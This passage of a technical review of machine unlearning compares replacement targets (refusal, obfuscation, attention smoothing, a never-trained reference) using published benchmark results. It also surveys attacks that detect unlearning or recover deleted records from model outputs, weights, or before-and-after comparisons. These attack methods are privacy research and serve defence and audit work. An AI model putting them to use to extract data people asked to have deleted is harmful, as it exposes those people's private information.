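With scores of 4, 1 and 0, the weights are normally 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Raising the temperature to 2.3, as the researchers did for TOFU, changes them to 0.69, 0.19 and 0.12. The teacher therefore relies less on the one word, such as an author's name, that would lead it to the fact.

The teacher takes the question and the true answer as input and outputs probabilities for the next token at each position, rather than writing a replacement answer. Zare Zade and colleagues had GPT-4o mark which words in TOFU's answers carried facts and which only served the grammar. As the temperature rose, words such as "is" and "the" stayed fairly likely, while the words carrying facts became much less likely. The model being unlearned learns to match these probabilities, so it keeps the form of the sentence but becomes less certain about its content. Above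 a temperature of about 4, the teacher almost always produced gibberish.

The proof that some temperature removes the facts and keeps the grammar assumes that facts fail at a lower temperature than grammar does. The measurements on TOFU are better evidence that they do. Smoothing only layers 6 to 8 worked nearly as well as smoothing all the layers, which fits earlier evidence that models store facts in their early layers.

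After the model had forgotten 5% of TOFU, an automatic judge found that 6.5% of its replies still implied the true answer, compared with 14% for NPO. A harder test is MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books, because it includes a real reference fine-tuned without the forgotten texts. The scores measure overlap with the original when the model continues a forgotten passage, and with the right answer when it replies to a question about one:

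| Model | News, passages | News, questions | Books, passages | Books, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 57.9 | 64.4 | 99.7 | 47.1 |
| NPO | 33.0 | 56.2 | 54.4 | 36.7 |
| Attention smoothing | 8.8 | 46.8 | 5.3 | 28.6 |
| Never-trained reference | 20.2 | 32.8 | 14.4 | 30.3 |

Zare Zade and colleagues count lower scores as better. Compared with the retrained reference model, however, attention smoothing scores close on questions about books, removes too little knowledge of the news, and suppresses the passages more than retraining would. It therefore gives a fluent target, but only a rough estimate of a never-trained model's answers.

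### Telling removal from burial

Methods that teach false answers may leave the true one in place under the new ones. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, call this *obfuscation* and define successful removal by entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H=-\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)$$

A method has removed a fact if the model's entropy over all possible answers to a question about that fact is about the same as that of a model trained without it. Obfuscation moves probability from the true answer to a few false ones, so the obfuscated model's entropy is expected to stay too low.

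The toy example shows what the definition catches and what it misses. These rows leave out "I don't know" and rescale the other three replies:

| Model | True answer | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Trained to assert answer A | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| Never-trained reference | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.97 |

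The model that asserts answer A fails, as it should. But the model trained to refuse has nearly the reference's entropy, even though it still gives the true answer the highest probability. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, regardless of which answer has the most, so any test based on it also needs to check accuracy.

Sun and colleagues therefore ask about the same fact in three ways. In the open format, they ask where the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born. In the yes-or-no format, they ask either whether he was born in Rantzau, which is correct, or whether he was born in Geneva. In the multiple-choice format, the options include the true answer and one of the false answers used in training.

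They compared NPO, a successor to the Harry Potter method, and their own method on Llama 3.1 8B, which had to forget two people from Wikipedia at a time. The successor, WHP+, has a teacher write passages about other people and replaces their names with the target's. Their own method, *DF-MCQ*, generates 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about each person and trains the model to find every option equally likely:

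$$\sum_{i} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)\,\big\|\,U\big)+\sum_{j} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid x_j)\,\big\|\,P_0(\cdot\mid x_j)\big)$$

Here $U$ gives all options the same probability. The second sum keeps the model's answers about 100 other celebrities close to the original model's answers, $P_0$. The developer doesn't need to know which option is correct.

| Measure | Original | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
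|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions refused (%) | 0 | 9.2 | 92.7 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | 74.3 | 36.7 | 18.9 |
| Multiple-choice entropy (maximum 1.61) | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| Accuracy on related facts to keep (%) | 76.7 | 73.1 | 63.2 |

WHP+ left accuracy well above the 20% expected from guessing. For one pair of people, accuracy rose from 49% before unlearning to 72% after. The model also answered "yes" to every yes-or-no question about the forgotten people, whether or not that was correct. WHP+'s false training passages caused errors about other facts too, such as placing the village of Rantzau in New York State.

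The figures for DF-MCQ are less conclusive than they look. Its loss trains the model to respond flatly to multiple-choice questions, so a flat response to more of them is expected. The refusals are more surprising, since no training example contained one, but the researchers adjusted the learning rate until the model refused. When forced to answer yes or no, the model answered "yes" to 78% of the true statements and to 58% and 66% of two sets of false ones. There were only 23 true statements, so the difference may be chance, but it could also be a trace of the old facts. Multiple-choice accuracy on related facts that the model was meant to keep also fell by more than 13 percentage points, although its open-ended answers about those facts didn't get worse.

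Sun and colleagues concede that there is "no clear boundary" between the two categories. They argue that, with enough different false answers, a model can drop the true link more easily than it can memorise all the false ones. AltPO's improvement from one false answer to five fits that argument, though its decline at ten doesn't.

### Should an unlearned model copy the reference's mistakes?

Those who favour the reference can argue that every other target reflects a developer's taste, because someone has to decide that a clown, a refusal or a random vector is acceptable. The reference's output depends only on the retained data, apart from random variation. Comparing a model with the reference can also show whether it has forgotten too much or too little. A person who asks a company to delete their data is asking for a model that never used it, so the reference is close to what they requested.

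The objection is that a reference model also makes things up. Yuan and colleagues' test showed this, and Mekala and colleagues' reference model did so with great confidence. Gu and colleagues count made-up substitutes as dishonest and give the Harry Potter method as an example. Inventing a career for a fictional wizard does little harm, but an invented description of the drug Vioxx could affect what a patient takes, and an invented criminal record could hurt a real person more than the true facts did.

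Mekala and colleagues, by contrast, want an unlearned model to give plausible answers even about people it has never encountered. They count incoherent replies as both a loss of usefulness and a privacy risk. A fluent, invented answer therefore fails Gu and colleagues' test but passes theirs. They leave open whether a developer should prefer "I don't know" to the answer of a retrained model that may hallucinate.

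Sun and colleagues' definition seems to avoid the conflict between honesty and fidelity, because they assume that a modern assistant refuses when it lacks an answer. A reference model never trained on the concept would then refuse too, and both standards would require the same reply. Yuan and colleagues' result shows that not every model refuses when it lacks an answer. How far the two standards conflict depends on how well the reference model detects that it lacks an answer, and that ability comes from its other training.

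A developer can also use the reference as the standard for the model's knowledge and choose its replies separately. When Zare Zade and colleagues added attention smoothing to the refusal training IDK+AP, the forgetting score on the 10% TOFU task rose from 61 to 87 out of 100, and usefulness also rose slightly. Filtering out low-confidence replies, as Mekala and colleagues suggest, would work less well on a faithful copy of the reference, because the reference gives wrong answers with high confidence. The case for an explicit refusal is therefore strong for medicines and real people, even if retraining is the right test of what knowledge remains in the model.

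### Facts the reference can still infer

A reference model that was never trained on the deleted data may still reveal more than the person requesting deletion would like. Sun and colleagues note that a name can suggest a nationality, so a model may predict someone's country of birth without any record of it. Other documents may also repeat the fact or give enough detail to work it out. On MUSE, the reference model scored 33 on questions about news articles it was not trained on, about half the original model's score, although some of that is probably due to incidental word overlap.

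Matching the reference would preserve these guesses. That is correct if the aim is to undo the use of particular documents, but not if the aim is to stop the model from naming the birthplace. The same applies to hazardous knowledge, because a capable model might reconstruct a removed procedure from the chemistry that remains. Exact retraining can even introduce privacy leaks. A developer who needs the answer to be unavailable also has to suppress the inference, which will leave the model with less knowledge than one never trained on the documents.

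## What each target reveals about the deletion

A model that matched the never-trained reference exactly would give an outside user no sign that a developer had deleted anything. Every other replacement target differs from the reference somewhere, and the difference can hint at the deletion. An observer might want to know whether a developer unlearned anything, what was removed, or whether a particular record was in the forget set. Evidence on one of these questions may not settle the others. For example, garbled replies about viruses suggest that someone removed virology, but they don't show which research papers were in the forget set. What an observer can learn also depends on whether they have only the model's replies or also its weights or an earlier version.

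### The Streisand effect

In unlearning, the *Streisand effect* means that abnormal behaviour on forgotten data draws attention to that data. It is named after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes the effect to large discrepancies between the unlearned model and a retrained one. The behaviour can be abnormal in either direction, so unusually low confidence or a true answer that always ranks last is also a clue.

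Di and colleagues checked for the effect after using label smoothing to remove random CIFAR-10 images. They compared the model's predicted classes for the forgotten images and for test images, and found no big difference. This comparison suits a random forget set but not the removal of a whole class, because a retrained model misclassifies every image in that class. The predicted classes can also match while the model's confidence differs.

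### Distances in the toy example

The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a rough idea of how far each target lies from the reference. With the reference $P$ first and the unlearned model $Q$ second, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The reference gives the four replies probabilities of 0.10, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, the last being the refusal. For a model that refuses 97% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other three replies, the four terms are 0.23, 1.48, 1.02 and −0.32, which add up to 2.41 nats (the logarithm is natural).

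| Model | True answer | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | "I don't know" | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Suppression | 0.001 | 0.400 | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.39 |
| Original, before unlearning | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.43 |
| Refusal | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 2.41 |

In the suppression row, the true answer has a probability of 0.001, and the other responses share the rest in their original proportions. The refusing model is further from the reference than the original model. Most of its divergence comes from the wrong answers, which the reference gives 70% of the time and the refusing model almost never gives.

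The divergence is also the average evidence one reply gives for telling the reference from the alternative. Suppose an observer knows both distributions and receives replies from the reference. To reach odds of 20 to 1 that the replies came from the reference, the observer needs about 28 replies when the alternative is the uniform model, 8 when it is the suppressed model, and one or two when it is the refusing model.

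If the replies come from the unlearned model instead, $P$ and $Q$ swap, and the divergences become 0.12 for uniform, 0.13 for suppression and 1.44 for refusal. Suppression now looks much less conspicuous because its main oddity is that it never gives the true answer, which the reference gives only one time in ten.

These probabilities are invented to illustrate the differences between targets, and a real user has no reference to compare with. The ranking also depends on the reference. If an assistant never trained on the concept would refuse almost every time, refusal would be the least conspicuous target. The stopping point matters too. In the earlier gradient-ascent example, the model was about 0.06 nats from the reference after eight steps but more than 0.7 after twelve.

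### Was the model unlearned?

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell apart an original language model and its unlearned version. The classifiers received either the text of the model's replies or the activations just before the model computes its logits. The team tested two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, using the hazardous knowledge in WMDP as the material to forget and MMLU for unrelated questions. Paper Notes, a website that summarises research papers, lists the four models as Zephyr-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B.

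The classifiers could exceed 90% accuracy even when the prompts had nothing to do with the forgotten material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models. The researchers' slides compare how well GPT-2, an older language model, predicts Yi-34B's replies before and after RMU. The two sets of replies separate clearly on the hazardous WMDP questions, but the shift is subtle on MMLU questions.

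NPO leaves traces in the model's text because it acts directly on word probabilities, and the damage spreads to replies on other subjects. RMU acts on activations, and its retain loss limits how much the activations for other material change. According to Paper Notes, unlearning in a small RMU model is hard to detect from its replies to unrelated questions but can still be detected from its activations.

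RMU can leave a model's reply unchanged and still be detectable from the model's activations. Suppose the original model's two leading tokens have logits of 5.0 and 3.0, and RMU changes them to 4.8 and 3.1. The model still chooses the same token, so a reader sees the same reply. But if the activations shift in a similar way on thousands of prompts, a classifier can learn the pattern.

To locate the traces, Chen, Pal and colleagues measured the activations along the direction in which they vary most. In Yi-34B, the shift after NPO was visible at the final layer. The shift after RMU was not visible there but did appear in part of layer 13. Classifiers could still detect RMU from the final layer, so its trace there must be more complicated than a shift along one direction.

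A small RMU model would be hard to identify from outside, because a hosted service normally gives its users text and not activations. The observer also needs examples of original and unlearned models to train a classifier. The slides report that a detector trained on one RMU model generally works on others, although Paper Notes describes poor transfer from the Llama model. The classifiers learned to separate a model from its edited copy, so they may also respond partly to signs of further training in general. They might then misclassify a model that had only been fine-tuned as unlearned.

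### What did the developer remove?

An observer who suspects unlearning can look for subjects on which the replies change character. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, measured how much replies about forgotten TOFU authors stood out from replies to other questions. Their attacker sees only the text from the unlearned model. The table shows five of the eleven methods, applied to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had to forget 10% of the authors. Higher is better in every column, and a high score for concealment means that the forgotten subjects are hard to spot:

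| Method | Forgetting | Retained questions | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| NPO | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Gradient ascent weighted by probability | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.48 |

The methods that did the least damage were the easiest to spot. Of the eleven, the five that scored above 0.9 on retained questions had concealment scores of 0.71 or lower, while the other six had concealment scores of at least 0.87. A likely reason is that a model that answers everything badly gives an observer no contrast, so a good concealment score means little unless the model still works. Liu, Zhang and colleagues similarly say that purely random output would protect privacy but leave a useless model.

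DPO, which several studies use to teach refusals, ranks in the middle here, but the order changes with model size. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, was the easiest method to spot on a 3-billion-parameter model. On the larger model, it hid the forgotten subjects well, but only because it had ruined almost everything else.

Refusals can reveal more than a topic. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) found that an observer with access only to a model's replies could identify the people or organisations concerned and reconstruct most of the forgotten questions. In their example, a developer trains a clinical assistant to forget a patient's HIV treatment. If the assistant answers other questions about the patient but refuses that one, the refusal reveals the connection between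 the patient and HIV treatment. This can happen without the forgotten answer leaking, so the usual tests of forgetting would miss it.

*Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the weights of image and video models can reveal which concepts were removed. When both the original and the edited weights were public, the researchers recovered the exact set of removed objects in nearly every test. They needed a list of candidate words that included the right ones, but they did not need to know the erasure method or how many concepts were missing.

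The tested methods, which included ESD, UCE and MACE, do not all use the same kind of target, but the choice of target gave almost no protection once an observer had the weights of both the original and unlearned models. Comparing the two models' pictures worked far less well than comparing their weights, especially when the developer had removed several concepts together. A changed picture also doesn't show whether the developer removed that concept deliberately or damaged it by accident.

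Deng and colleagues did not test a user who has only the edited model's pictures. The target should matter more for such a user. A clown in response to a celebrity's name immediately suggests tampering, whereas an ordinary cat in response to "Grumpy Cat" could mean that the model never learned about that animal.

### Was this record in the forget set?

Testing a single record is harder, because removing one fact may hardly change the model's other replies. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this case called FUMA, using 258 unlearned versions of Llama 2 7B. Most of these versions have had one question-and-answer pair removed. The observer knows that the model has unlearned something and has to pick the forgotten question from a list, without seeing its answer.

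The researchers' own full text, *FUMA* by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, gives results for 101 of these models with five candidate questions each. The other four candidates come either from all topics or from the same topic as the forgotten one. The table shows how often the first guess was right:

| What the observer uses | Candidates from all topics (%) | Candidates from the same topic (%) |
|---|---|---|
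| Chance | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Replies, judged by GPT-4 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Loss on the question | 19.8 | 14.8 |
| Loss over several sampled answers | 22.7 | 20.7 |
| Weights, simple measure | 40.5 | 34.6 |
| Weights, best measure | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The observer did little better than guessing without the weights, even when given the model's probabilities. The best measure that used the weights was almost always right. It also worked with a much wider choice, picking the right question from 2,878 possibilities 90% of the time across 30 models that had each unlearned a fact about a public figure.

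Some features of the set-up favoured an observer with the weights. The developer made 600 training passes over a single fact, which concentrates the change on one question. Training also used a low-rank adapter, and the best measure relied on distinguishing the adapter's weights from the rest of the model. Merging the two would make that harder, unless the original model was also available for comparison. The attack's confidence rose with the number of forgotten questions about a topic, so removing more facts did not help to hide them.

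The study covers four unlearning methods, but its main experiments use only gradient difference, so they don't show whether refusal or another target would expose a single record to the same degree. The weak results for text also don't contradict *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*. Chen, Pal and colleagues removed whole fields of hazardous knowledge and trained a classifier to detect that something had changed. Mou and colleagues removed one fact, chose settings that kept the replies plausible, and asked GPT-4 to identify the fact without training it for the task.

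### Comparing the model before and after

An observer with outputs from before and after a deletion may be able to identify the deleted record from the change, without knowing how a model never trained on that record would answer. In the toy example, the probability of the true answer falls from 0.85 in the original model to 0.10 in the reference. That fall stands out if the two models answer questions about everyone else in much the same way. Matching the reference is the best way to hide a deletion from an observer who sees only one model, but it does not hide the change from an observer who sees both versions.

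Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, showed that comparing a classifier's outputs before and after exact retraining can reveal that a record was deleted. They assumed that the observer could query both versions and see the probability of each class, as a customer of an online service might by saving old results. They measured success by AUC, the chance of ranking a deleted record above one never in the training data, so 0.5 is guessing. For a decision tree, an attack on the original model alone scored close to 0.5, and one that used both versions scored 0.89. In 85% of cases, the comparison also made the attacker more confident about whether the record had been in the training data.

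Deleting the record therefore exposed it more than leaving it in would have. The harm was greatest for models that generalise well, because they otherwise reveal little about which records they were trained on. Deleting several records together did not prevent the attack.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tried four defences. Publishing only the highest probabilities did not help, even when the service gave just one. Publishing only the predicted class helped, as did temperature scaling, which alters how confident the published probabilities look, and differential privacy, which adds noise in training to limit how much any one record can affect the model.

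Language models have the same weakness. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) reports that querying a model before and after unlearning can reveal which texts the developer removed, and that access to the weights can allow someone to reconstruct them. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes an attack that uses the logits of both versions to extract the deleted data, even when the new version was retrained entirely without it. A hosted service can withdraw the old version, but a developer who has released the weights can't recall copies already downloaded.

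### When a deletion should be visible

For a private person, the fact of the deletion can be sensitive. Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out that if a model for choosing drug doses was trained on a patient's records, anyone who learns this also learns that the patient has the disease the drug treats. A stalker or a journalist with a list of people who had asked a company to remove them would know whom to look into. For these requests, a target close to the never-trained reference is the safest choice, provided nobody can compare the unlearned model with the old one.

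Secrecy matters less for hazardous knowledge. A developer may well announce that a model no longer contains it, and the subjects in WMDP are public. Detecting the deletion still helps an attacker decide which models are worth trying to restore, a risk that Chen, Pal and colleagues raise. An artist who opts out of an image model may even want the removal to be public, so that other users know they object.

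The person who made the request has a stronger claim to know than anyone else. Tiwary and colleagues call the provider's ability to show that a deletion took place *auditability*. They measure it with the gap between the log-probabilities that the original model $\theta_0$ and the unlearned model $\theta_u$ give to the old answer, averaged over its tokens:

$$G=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\left[\log p_{\theta_0}(y_t)-\log p_{\theta_u}(y_t)\right]$$

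The provider computes $G$ for the requested data and for retained data. If the gaps are clearly larger for the requested data, the provider has evidence that the unlearning affected the right material. Gradient ascent often failed this test on TOFU, but most other methods passed it, including DPO, NPO and RMU.

For methods that fail, a second round of training called GapWiden raises $G$ to at least 6 on the forgotten answers and holds it near zero on the retained ones. A gap of 6 makes each token of the old answer about 400 times less likely on average. In the toy example, if each reply is treated as one token, the true answer would need to fall from 0.85 to about 0.002, whereas the reference gives it 0.10, a gap of 2.1. Evidence this strong therefore requires the model to avoid the answer more than a never-trained model would, which is the kind of abnormal behaviour that causes the Streisand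 effect. GapWiden did make the forgotten data easier for outsiders to spot.

Tiwary and colleagues propose showing the gap to the provider and hiding it from users. In their system, GapVeil, the *original* model drafts each reply. If the draft has a large gap, the system discards it and tries again without the words that the draft introduced. Without GapVeil, the attacker's AUC on the 3-billion-parameter model differed from chance by 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the unlearning method. With GapVeil, it differed by 0.11 to 0.15. This is a clear improvement for RMU, which started at 0.23, but not for gradient ascent, which started at 0.10.

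The system also rejects some correct replies when forgotten and retained material overlap. On MUSE's news articles, the average score on retained material fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

A person who asked for erasure might object more fundamentally that the provider still has to keep a model containing the data, because GapVeil needs the original model to write every reply. The gap shows that the provider made a second model that behaves differently, but the person has to trust the provider's account of how it uses the two. Tiwary and colleagues also warn that anyone who obtained either model's weights might use the widened gap to extract the deleted data. Their approach therefore suits a hosted service that keeps its weights secret, and they advise against using it for downloadable models.
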